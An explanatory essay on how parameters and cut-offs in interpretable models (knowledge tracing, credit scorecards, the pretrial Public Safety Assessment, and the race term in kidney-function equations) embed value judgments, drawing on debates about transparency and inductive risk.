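# Value judgments in the parameters of interpretable models

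## Three transparent models and the numbers inside them

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose whole calculation a person can follow. Some are points tables, where you tick boxes and add up the score; others are formulas a line or two long. Tutoring software uses such models to decide when a student has practised a skill enough. Lenders use them to decide who gets credit, and judges in the United States consult them when setting conditions for pretrial release. Neural networks can do much of the same work, but the simple models remain in use, partly because outsiders can check them. According to *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, a text for practitioners, a well-built credit scorecard is easy to audit and "trivial to explain" to a rejected applicant.

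Every interpretable model contains parameters, which are numbers that someone fixes before applying the model to a person. Examples are the number of points a model assigns to a missed court date and, in a tutoring program, the chance that a student guesses the right answer. A model has formula-level transparency when its maker discloses the inputs, the equation and the parameter values. The maker does not have to disclose the reasons for choosing those values.

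Publishing the numbers does not end arguments about them. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a checklist that US courts use before trial, has a fixed point system that anyone can look up, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that supports it. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes an Idaho law that imposes broad transparency duties on pretrial tools. Yet the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and more than 100 other groups signed a statement of concern about such tools, according to Law360's *Bail Reform's Surge Puts New Spin On Old Fears Of Bias*. In Wisconsin Law Journal's *Supporters opponents argue racial preconceptions skew pretrial assessments* (2020), Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a trade body for bail insurers and agents, complained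 that nobody who built these systems had bothered to test for racial bias.

Clayton was mistaken about the PSA. Its developers reported in 2013 that defendants in each score category failed at similar rates regardless of race or gender, according to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019). But such a test addresses only one kind of objection. Someone can accept the result, understand every point in the table, and still believe that an arrest is the wrong thing to predict, or that the line between a low and a high score is in the wrong place.

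What an overseer needs to judge such numbers depends on what the numbers are and where they come from. An overseer here is anyone entitled to check or challenge the model, whether a regulator, court, auditor, teacher or judge, or the person the model scores. Three models, one each from teaching, lending and criminal justice, show most of the variety.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) estimates, after each answer, whether a student knows a particular skill. Corbett and Anderson gave the method its standard form in *Knowledge tracing* (1994), and *StanBKT* (2026) still ranks it among the most widely studied and applied ways of modelling students. Slater and Baker note in *Degree of Error in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Estimates* that Cognitive Tutor, a family of courses that runs on BKT, reaches hundreds of thousands of students a year.

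The method treats knowledge of a skill as all or nothing. The software has no direct view of it, only a record of right and wrong answers, and so it keeps a running probability, L, that the student knows the skill. Four parameters, with separate values for each skill, govern how L moves:

- Initial knowledge (L₀) is the probability that a student knows the skill before the first question. It is a prior, meaning an assumption that the designer builds in about a person or a parameter before seeing the relevant data.
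- The learning rate (T) is the chance that a student who lacks the skill acquires it between one question and the next.
- The guess rate (G) is the chance of a right answer without the skill.
- The slip rate (S) is the chance of a wrong answer with it.

A right answer can come about in two ways. Either the student knows the skill and does not slip, which has probability L(1 − S), or the student lacks it and guesses well, which has probability (1 − L)G. Bayes' theorem sets the new estimate equal to the first of these as a share of both together:

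L after a right answer = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

A wrong answer is either a slip or an honest failure, and the same reasoning gives:

L after a wrong answer = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The software then allows for the possibility that the student learned something from the question. Writing L′ for the estimate that one of those two formulas has just produced:

L for the next question = L′ + (1 − L′)T

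In the classical version, students never forget, so this last step can only raise the estimate. When L passes a cut-off, usually 0.95, the software marks the skill as mastered and moves the student on. A cut-off, which many sources call a threshold, is the score or probability at which the decision changes.

Suppose a skill has an initial knowledge estimate of 0.5, a guess rate of 0.2, a slip rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the student's first answer is right, the estimate becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, and the learning step raises it to 0.84. A second right answer brings it to 0.96, which is above the 0.95 threshold, so practice stops after two questions.

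If a student gets the first question wrong, the estimate drops from 0.5 to 0.11, and the learning step brings it back to 0.20. Three right answers in a row then raise it to 0.58, 0.87 and 0.97. One early mistake, careless or not, has doubled the number of questions needed from two to four. The learning rate also keeps the estimate from falling to zero. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (Van de Sande, 2013) derives the value the estimate approaches when a student keeps answering wrongly, (1 − G)T / (1 − G − S), which is about 0.11 with these parameters.

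The result is sensitive to numbers that look like technical details. If the guess rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, two right answers give an estimate of 0.92, and the same student now has to do a third question.

The inputs to the formula matter as much. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching materials on the method, explains that only the first attempt at each question counts and that software usually treats a request for help as a wrong answer. So in the example above, a student who asks for a hint on the first question falls to 0.20, just like the student who got it wrong. A teacher who encourages students to ask for help might well object. Joseph Beck and colleagues built a version with two values of each parameter, one for questions where the student asked for help and one for the other questions. It predicted answers no better than the ordinary version, but it was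 useful for studying the effects of help.

### A credit scorecard

A scorecard gives points for each characteristic of a person and adds them up. Lenders build their own or buy scores from a credit bureau, such as SCHUFA in Germany. The points come from a statistical procedure, and the arithmetic is not hard to follow. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the stages of the procedure.

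The builder starts with past loans, some repaid and some not, and divides each borrower characteristic into bands. Time in the current job, for example, might be divided into under a year, one to five years, and more than five years. For each band the builder computes a weight of evidence, which *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) defines as the logarithm of the ratio of the share of good borrowers who fall in the band to the share of bad borrowers who do. Suppose 40% of the borrowers who repaid had been in their job for more than five years, compared with 20% of those who defaulted. The weight of evidence for that band is ln(0.40/0.20), or 0.69. If the under-a-year band holds 15% of the borrowers who repaid and 30% of those who defaulted, its weight is −0.69. A weight of zero means that the two shares are equal, so being in the band doesn't help the lender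 predict whether a borrower will repay.

Next comes logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It works with odds, here the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default, and more exactly with their logarithm, because on that scale the contributions of separate characteristics add up:

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁ × (weight of evidence for job) + b₂ × (weight of evidence for income) + …

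The b's are fitted parameters, which the builder estimates from past data. They correct for overlap between variables, so if people with long service also tend to have high incomes, the regression will not count the same favorable evidence twice.

Logarithms of odds are awkward to read, so lenders convert them to a friendlier scale. DZone's *Credit scoring analytics and scorecard development* gives a typical recipe, in which 600 points stand for odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 points double the odds. Two constants do the conversion:

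score = 487.1 + 28.85 × ln(odds)

The multiplier is 20 / ln 2, so each doubling of the odds adds 20 points. The starting figure makes odds of 50 to 1 equal a score of 600.

| Score | Odds of repayment | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 12.5 to 1 | 7.4% |
| 580 | 25 to 1 | 3.8% |
| 600 | 50 to 1 | 2.0% |
| 620 | 100 to 1 | 1.0% |

With a coefficient of 1, the band for long service in a job adds 28.85 × 0.69, or 20 points, and the band for short service takes off 20. With a coefficient of 0.5, long service adds 10 points and short service takes off 10. The scaling often ends with rounding to whole numbers, according to *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025). A clerk can then work out a customer's score by hand, which *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes as part of the scorecard's historical form.

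The 600, the 50 and the 20 are free choices that don't affect who gets a loan. A lender could start the scale at 500 and use 40 points for each doubling of the odds, and applicants would rank in the same order, apart from rounding. The choice of cut-off, however, decides who is approved. A lender that approves everyone from 580 upwards accepts people right at the cut-off, about one in 26 of whom will default. Raising the cut-off to 600 turns away a group of whom more than 96% would have repaid. These figures hold only if the scorecard is calibrated, meaning that about 4% of people given a 4% risk do default.

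Builders also decide which factors a model may use. *A critical review* notes that race and gender are usually excluded. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate on grounds including race, sex and marital status, and the rules under it require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. As O'Shaughnessy points out, the lender need not describe exactly how each factor affected the application. A scorecard can therefore be readable to the bank and its regulator while the applicant sees only a short list of reasons.

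### The Public Safety Assessment

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, whose work Arnold Ventures now carries on, completed the PSA in 2013. It covers adults who have been booked into jail after an arrest and whose cases are still open. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, and many counties use it too. Court staff run hundreds of thousands of assessments a year.

The checklist uses nine factors to predict three outcomes: a missed court hearing, a new arrest before the case ends, and a new arrest for a violent offence in the same period. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists all the points assigned to each factor.

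| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
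| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed hearings in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Conversion tables turn the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The violence total instead produces a flag if it reaches four points.

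Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and one missed hearing last year. He gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points for failure to appear, which convert to a score of 4, and 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points for new arrest, which convert to a score of 5. His two points for violence do not trigger a flag. Stanford Law School reports that, in the data behind the tool, 31% of people with a 4 for failure to appear missed a hearing and 48% of people with a 5 for new arrest were arrested again. If he had just turned 23, he would not get the two points for youth, and his new-arrest score would be 4. In that group, 30% were arrested again.

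The developers estimated the PSA's weights from about half of their 1.5 million case records, which came from nearly 300 jurisdictions and dated from 2001 to 2011. They tried hundreds of factors and kept the nine that predicted best. Interview answers about topics such as employment or drug use did not improve the predictions. The developers used logistic regression to calculate an odds ratio for each factor, which is how many times higher the odds of failure are when the factor is present. They then rounded the ratios to make scoring easier and the tool more general. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids users to change the factors, points or conversion tables, or to add up the points by hand, to avoid errors in scoring.

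Each locality decides what a score leads to. The PSA does not include a recommendation to release or detain. Local officials draw up a grid, the Release Conditions Matrix, that matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision. The organisation's guidance, *Responsible Use of the PSA*, tells them to base it on "their shared values and priorities" and on what the jurisdiction can afford, so grids differ. The shoplifter's scores of 4 and 5 put him on the middle of three levels in Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, and the birthday would have moved him down to the lowest. A matrix from the City of New Orleans put the same scores on the fourth of five levels, and the birthday would not have changed that. The comparison is rough because the levels mean different things in the two places, but both use the same points table.

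### Where the numbers come from

The numbers in these models come from four sources. Developers estimate some from past data, set limits on others before or after estimating them, and assume a third group beforehand. The rest are policy choices.

| Origin | BKT | Credit scorecard | PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from data | Initial knowledge, learning, guess and slip rates, where developers fit them | Weights of evidence and regression coefficients | Odds ratio for each factor |
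| Limited by the designer | Ceilings on guess and slip | Zero weight for barred characteristics; whole points | Rounded weights |
| Assumed beforehand | Values borrowed from earlier work; no forgetting | None in the basic method | Failure rates from the original sites, until a court has its own |
| Chosen as policy | Mastery cut-off | Lowest score that gets a loan | Four points for a violence flag; release levels |

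The same parameter can belong in different rows for different systems. Developers with plenty of records usually fit the guess rate and commonly cap it, at 0.3 in Corbett and Anderson's original proposal. *BEAGLE* (2026), a system that simulates people learning to program, neither fits nor caps it. It takes its values from earlier work (initial knowledge 0.10, learning rate 0.25, slip 0.05, guess 0.20) and counts a skill as mastered at 0.7. With those values, two right answers raise the estimated probability that a simulated learner knows a skill from 0.10 to 0.87, which is above *BEAGLE*'s cutoff but below the usual one. A reader who sees "guess = 0.20" in a published formula cannot tell whether the developer estimated it from thousands of students, set it at a cap, or took it from another paper.

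All of these numbers also depend on which outcome the developers choose to predict. Nobody can observe whether a student knows fractions, so developers tune BKT to predict the student's next answer and treat accurate predictions as evidence about knowledge. Lenders predict default. The PSA's developers predicted arrest, which differs from both committing an offence and being convicted of one. If they had used convictions, they would have had to estimate every weight in the "new arrest" column again.

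The other is which data count, which the instructions to staff set out in detail. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a missed hearing counts if the court issued a warrant and did not withdraw it the same day. It counts even if no record shows that the summons arrived, or if the person says he was in hospital. Staff may pass that explanation on to the judge, but the score does not change. Someone who misses one morning in court when two of his cases are listed has two failures to appear. Juvenile records and anything the person says in an interview do not count. A 20-day jail sentence counts as a prior sentence even if good behaviour cut it to ten days, but several 10-day sentences imposed on the same date do not, because the rule requires a single sentence of at least 14 days. No instruction can fill the gap left by people kept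 in jail, who had no chance to miss a hearing or to stay out of trouble, so the developers could study only people whom a court had released.

### Contestable and merely uncertain

A value judgment is a judgment about what matters, or about which error is worse, that data alone cannot settle. Data can settle many disputes about parameters, however. Slater and Baker generated artificial students from known BKT parameters and then tried to recover those parameters from the students' answers. When the true guess rate was 0.25, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.12 with 25 students and 0.04 with 500. Two developers who disagree about a guess rate can therefore resolve the dispute by collecting more answers.

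More data sometimes cannot settle which parameter values to use. A model may lack identifiability, which means that even unlimited data would not single out one set of values. Or several different models, called a Rashomon set, may predict about equally well on the same data. The choice can matter a good deal to the people affected. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026), which compares BKT with five other models, warns that models of similar predictive quality can still lead to different decisions about who advances. When data cannot settle the choice, someone has to make it on other grounds, though this does not by itself turn a question of fact into a question of value.

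The mastery cut-off is different because it involves a value judgment from the start. Suppose two teachers accept every probability that the software produces. One worries most about students who move on with a gap that will cause them trouble later, while the other worries most about students who sit through exercises they no longer need. The teachers disagree about the error-cost ratio, which is how many times worse one kind of mistake is than the other, and a larger sample of answers would not settle their disagreement. Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of acting wrongly because one has accepted or rejected a claim in error. Software that declares mastery accepts the claim that a student knows a skill, so somebody has to decide how certain that claim must be before the software accepts it.

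A choice that data cannot settle becomes contestable when it also shifts burdens from some people to others, and when those who carry the burdens could give reasons that the people choosing ought to weigh. The man in hospital has such a reason. Nobody has cause to object to anchoring a credit scale at 600, although no data could show that 600 is the right anchor. Value judgments also do not stay open for ever. Congress settled by legislation whether American lenders may consider race in credit decisions, without waiting for a finding about how well race predicts default.

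One number often raises both a statistical question and a moral one. A pending charge adds three points to the PSA's scale for new arrest, more than any other factor. Better records would help estimate whether the evidence supports three points rather than two. Whether an untried charge should count for more than a past conviction depends on what the state owes people it presumes innocent. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research replies that the tool uses the same information judges normally consider. That argument relies on existing practice, so a critic of the practice can reject it without disputing any figure in the table.

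## The view that a readable formula gives overseers what they need

When a formula is published, people can argue about whether a pending charge should count for three points. On one view, this is most of what an overseer needs, because anyone can check a visible number, work out how it affects a particular case, try a different number, and ask whoever chose it to justify it. Among the view's best-known defenders, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin compares readable models with complicated ones, while Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, who work in computer science, economics and law, compare algorithms with human beings.

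### Readable models and explained ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticizes the use of black boxes, models that are either too complicated for a person to follow or trade secrets. Sellers of such models often offer explanations, which usually come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Rudin argues that these explanations must sometimes be wrong, because if the simpler model matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a defendant cannot tell whether his is one of them.

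An imitation can also match a model's scores while misrepresenting how the model computes them. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of its scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks they may have been mistaken. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not. A published points table would have shown whether COMPAS used race.

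Rudin argues that simple and complex models often predict about equally well on records with meaningful variables, such as age and number of convictions. This counters the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better. Her main example is a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. A defendant can check these rules against his own record in a minute. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake.

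Rudin would forbid companies to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) would make the deployer prove that no such model exists. Rudin also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Part of her motive is accountability, because the company that sold a complicated score loses nothing if a mistyped entry makes a prisoner serve extra years.

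### Algorithms and human discretion

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) compares algorithms with the people who would otherwise decide. A manager who turns down a job applicant may lie about the reason or may not know it. The paper cites eye-tracking research in which hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on each résumé. An investigator can't repeat a manager's review with one line of the résumé changed, but can change one feature of the applicant in an algorithm's input and see whether the decision changes.

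They also argue that algorithms force people to be explicit about conflicting goals. Suppose a university wants high first-year grades and a racially diverse class. An admissions committee can balance the two aims for years without stating how much weight each gets. If the university ranks applicants by predicted grades, it can calculate how far the average predicted grade would fall at each level of diversity, and then it has to pick a level. The calculation does not show which level is right, but it leaves the university's choice on record, where others can challenge it.

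Overseers can use the same records to assign responsibility, because somebody chose the outcome to predict, the inputs to consider and the past cases to learn from. If a firm says it chose to predict punctuality because it values punctuality most, a court can check that claim against years of the firm's performance reviews.

The 22-year-old shoplifter, whose seven points gave him a new-arrest score of 5 on the PSA, shows how the combined argument works:

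1. His lawyer can check the number by adding 2 + 3 + 1 + 1.
2. She can compute the effect of one factor on his case. The pending charge supplies three of his seven points.
3. She can try an alternative. If a pending charge earned one point, his total would be five and his score would drop to 4.
4. She knows whom to hold responsible. The developers set the points, and local officials decided what a score of 5 leads to.

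Kleinberg and colleagues say, however, that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do from its code alone, and that an investigator has to run it. Reading a points table is nearly the same as running it. But they also want the law to require firms to store the training data and other materials behind the model, so that outsiders can test different choices. Formula-level transparency doesn't include those materials. The lawyer can find out what happens if a pending charge earns one point, but not whether one point would predict arrests as well as three.

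### Which parts of a model a reader can understand

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three meanings, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses to sort simple models.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time. A person can do this easily for the PSA, and with a calculator for BKT. But a model's type doesn't guarantee that it is simulatable. Lipton notes that a linear model with very many terms can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

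A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately. Simple models seem to meet this standard, but Lipton warns that their weights are fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. On a credit scorecard, the weight for time in a job would probably change too if the builder dropped income from the model.

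*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, means understanding the procedure that produced the parameters. For linear models, one can prove that the fitting procedure settles on a single answer. That is reassuring to someone who has the data and can repeat the procedure, which is impossible with only the finished points table.

Lipton also describes a case, first reported by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Using the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken that treatment away. A doctor who could read the weight for asthma would probably object to it, which counts in favour of readable models. But she would need to know how hospitals treat these patients, which the formula doesn't show.

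All three of Lipton's meanings concern how a model calculates. A reader could understand the PSA in each of these ways and still not know why its developers chose to predict arrests instead of convictions.

### Readable but secret

A model can be simple and still be hidden from the people it scores. According to Rudin, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. In a later paper, *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) defend this kind of secrecy for lenders. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants reasons, and the three point out that each true reason reveals a piece of a simple model. A competitor could send in invented applications, collect the reasons and build a copy. They warn that lenders who cannot prevent this may stay with black boxes and unreliable explanations.

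The proposed method applies to models made of rules, where meeting any one rule triggers a refusal. Suppose one rule rejects everyone with an income below $5,000. The lender tells a 20-year-old rejected under that rule that it rejects people who have an income below $5,000 and are 20 or younger. That is true, but it hides that the lender also rejects older people with the same income. A program picks the extra conditions so that the stated reason covers as few past applicants as possible without getting too long. The lender adds a notice that other reasons may exist.

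Such an explanation is completely faithful as Zhong and colleagues define the term, yet the applicant could easily conclude from it that turning 21 might help, when it would not. Weller had already warned in *Challenges for Transparency* (2017) that a company can choose, from many faithful explanations, the one that suits its purposes. Under this scheme, the lender's staff and a regulator with access to the model can take all four of the steps above, but the applicant can't reliably take any of the first three.

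Another reason for lenders to keep a score secret is that applicants might game it. Rudin answers that a good score can't be gamed, because the way to raise it is to become a better borrower. Real scores don't meet that standard. Lipton observes that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

### The race coefficient in the kidney equation

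Lipton suggested that explanations help people contest a decision only if they rest on falsifiable claims and people can change the decision when those claims prove false. A number in a kidney medicine formula met both conditions, and its removal is the best example of a readable formula helping people contest decisions.

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, which is how much the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly requires an infusion, so laboratories usually estimate it (eGFR) from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. From 1999, a widely used American equation also included race. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* recounts that researchers had seen higher average creatinine in Black patients and attributed it to muscle mass. The race correction was a multiplier that raised a Black patient's eGFR by 21.2% in one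 common equation and 15.9% in another, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration*.

The effect near a cut-off is easy to compute. American patients who are not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have the same creatinine, and the equation gives 18 for both before any adjustment for race. The white patient qualifies, but the equation multiplies the Black patient's result by 1.159, giving 20.9, so he does not qualify until his unadjusted figure drops to about 17.3.

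Clinicians and community groups campaigned against the multiplier. They objected to treating race as biology, and others asked which value a multiracial patient should get. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function and heard testimony from patients and trainees, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. In 2021 it recommended an equation that researchers had refitted without race. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* had estimated from patient records that Black patients would reach the transplant cut-off a median of 1.9 years sooner without the multiplier.

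The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned race-based estimates in July 2022. In January 2023 it told hospitals to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost. According to SRTR, the US transplant registry, candidates qualified if an old result was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it. The formula was simple enough that a hospital could recalculate a result from years earlier using the old blood test and a calculator.

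By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median credit of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that transplants for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly. Of the people who received credit, 7,484 had a transplant during the study.

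These figures measure the effect of the waiting-time credit, not of the new equation. They come from comparing rates before and after the policy, in a period when transplants were increasing overall, so they are good evidence that the credit helped but not proof. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, suggested that some people had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, and that some hospitals lacked the resources to track down old laboratory results.

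Williams (2023) defends the multiplier in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, arguing that the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured kidney function. He cites a projection that the new equation would remove a kidney disease diagnosis from 5.51 million non-Black adults. The study that found the 1.9-year delay also found that estimates with the multiplier agreed less well with measured function than estimates without it, but an earlier study of the same group of patients had found the opposite. Everyone in this dispute could see the multiplier, but they still needed patients with directly measured kidney function to test it.

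### A number with a label

The multiplier was unusually easy to dispute because it was labeled with the name of a racial group, so readers knew immediately whom it affected. A BKT guess rate of 0.2 may also suit some students better than others, but the formula does not show which ones.

Defenders of readable formulas can reply that terms with no racial label get removed too. In October 2024, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network removed two terms from the index it uses to grade kidneys from deceased donors, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026). The terms were the donor's race and hepatitis C infection, which is an ordinary medical fact.

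This answers part of the objection, because it shows that specialists can find and remove a number even when it isn't obvious whom it affects. But OPTN runs the index and has national data on transplant outcomes, and any transplant surgeon knows what hepatitis C means for a kidney. A parent looking at a guess rate has no such data or training, and researchers have had to run experiments to find out whether ordinary readers notice a bad number.

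Labeling a term as racial does not guarantee its quick removal either. The kidney multiplier was in use for more than 20 years before the task force rejected it. Durham (2025) reports that 42 risk calculators and five laboratory tests still used race or ethnicity in March 2025. Doctors also use a common lung test that uses a different normal capacity for Black people, which makes it harder for Black patients to get on the transplant list. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more medical specialties and institutions have been giving up such tools.

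## Two views on whether values stop at the cut-off

Anyone who wants to dispute a published model has to work out which of its numbers rest on value judgments. On one view, only the cut-off does. The model estimates a probability from evidence, and a judge, lender or teacher then decides how high that probability must be before acting. On the other view, the model's builders already made value judgments when they chose what to predict and how to fit the model, and choosing a cut-off later cannot remove those judgments.

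If the first view is right, the shoplifter's lawyer should accept his new-arrest score of 5 and argue about what the county does with people who score 5. If the second is right, she also has reason to question how he got that score. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about a similar division of labour between scientists and the people who act on their findings.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

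Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making a value judgment when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so whoever accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Rudner set aside the familiar points that scientists choose their topics and have human biases, because the choice of a topic comes before the research and a careful scientist can try to keep biases out.

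Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and let the people who act on it weigh the consequences. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The same probability of contamination might be tolerable for the monkey and far too high for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe may serve one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be too strict for every user with less at stake.

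### From a probability to a cut-off

Jeffrey's users choose the action with the better expected result. This rule sets a cut-off probability for intervening, based on the losses from two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that harm will follow if an official does nothing. Intervening when no harm would have followed causes a loss of C_false, and doing nothing when harm does follow causes a loss of C_miss. Each loss is how much worse the result is than if the official had made the right decision in the same situation.

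- Intervening is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false.
- Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss.

Intervening is at least as good when (1 − p) × C_false is no greater than p × C_miss. Adding p × C_false to both sides and dividing gives the rule:

intervene when p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed harm and a needless intervention are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a missed harm is four times as bad, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The ratio can also be calculated from the cut-off. A court that intervenes at 20% is treating a missed harm as four times as bad (0.80 / 0.20), even if nobody there has ever discussed the ratio. Four in five people exactly at that cut-off would have done no harm. Similarly, tutoring software that waits for a 0.95 probability of mastery treats moving a student on too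 early as 19 times as bad as holding one back needlessly.

Suppose the doctor and the vet both accept the laboratory report, which gives the vaccine a 1% chance of contamination. If using a bad batch on children is 10,000 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the cut-off is about 0.01% and the doctor should discard the batch. If the ratio for monkeys is 20, the cut-off is 4.8% and the vet can use it.

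### Findings that state their own uncertainty

Often nobody can give a trustworthy probability. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that experts can still leave value judgments to others if they hedge their findings properly. He thinks they should do so because elected institutions should choose a society's goals, and experts who build moral assumptions into their findings would be making that choice for them.

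Betz grants that a scientist who must answer yes or no to an uncertain question has to decide how much risk of error to accept. But she can avoid a yes-or-no answer by giving a range, running several models, varying a doubtful assumption and reporting each result, or stating a finding as conditional on a given error rate. Betz thinks she can keep weakening the claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic. His example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a form of statement for each.

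A hedged version of the shoplifter's score would be that, among people with a 5 whom courts released in the original sites, 48% were arrested again before their cases ended. Hardly anyone could dispute that, but it leaves open whether the figure applies to this man in this county.

### A table that local officials fill in

The PSA's designers tried to build this separation into court procedure by having each locality write the table that turns scores into release conditions. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* recommends that a group of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail staff and victim services fill in the table together. Its list of the group's usual members does not include people who have awaited trial.

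The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* contains the grid below. Level 1 is release without supervision. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are release with administrative, standard and intensive supervision, and level 5 is a detention hearing. A violence flag moves a person up one level.

| Failure-to-appear score | New arrest 1 | New arrest 2 | New arrest 3 | New arrest 4 | New arrest 5 | New arrest 6 |
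|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |
| 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | – | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | – | – | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The dashes mark pairs of scores that are impossible under the points system. For example, someone with no points for failure to appear has no pending charge, conviction or missed hearing, so he can get at most two points for new arrest, both for youth.

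In the grid, a person who scores 2 for failure to appear and 5 for new arrest goes to level 4, while a person with the scores reversed goes to level 3. This seems to reflect a judgment that a new arrest is worse than a missed hearing, though part of the difference may be factual, since a 5 doesn't necessarily represent the same probability on both scales.

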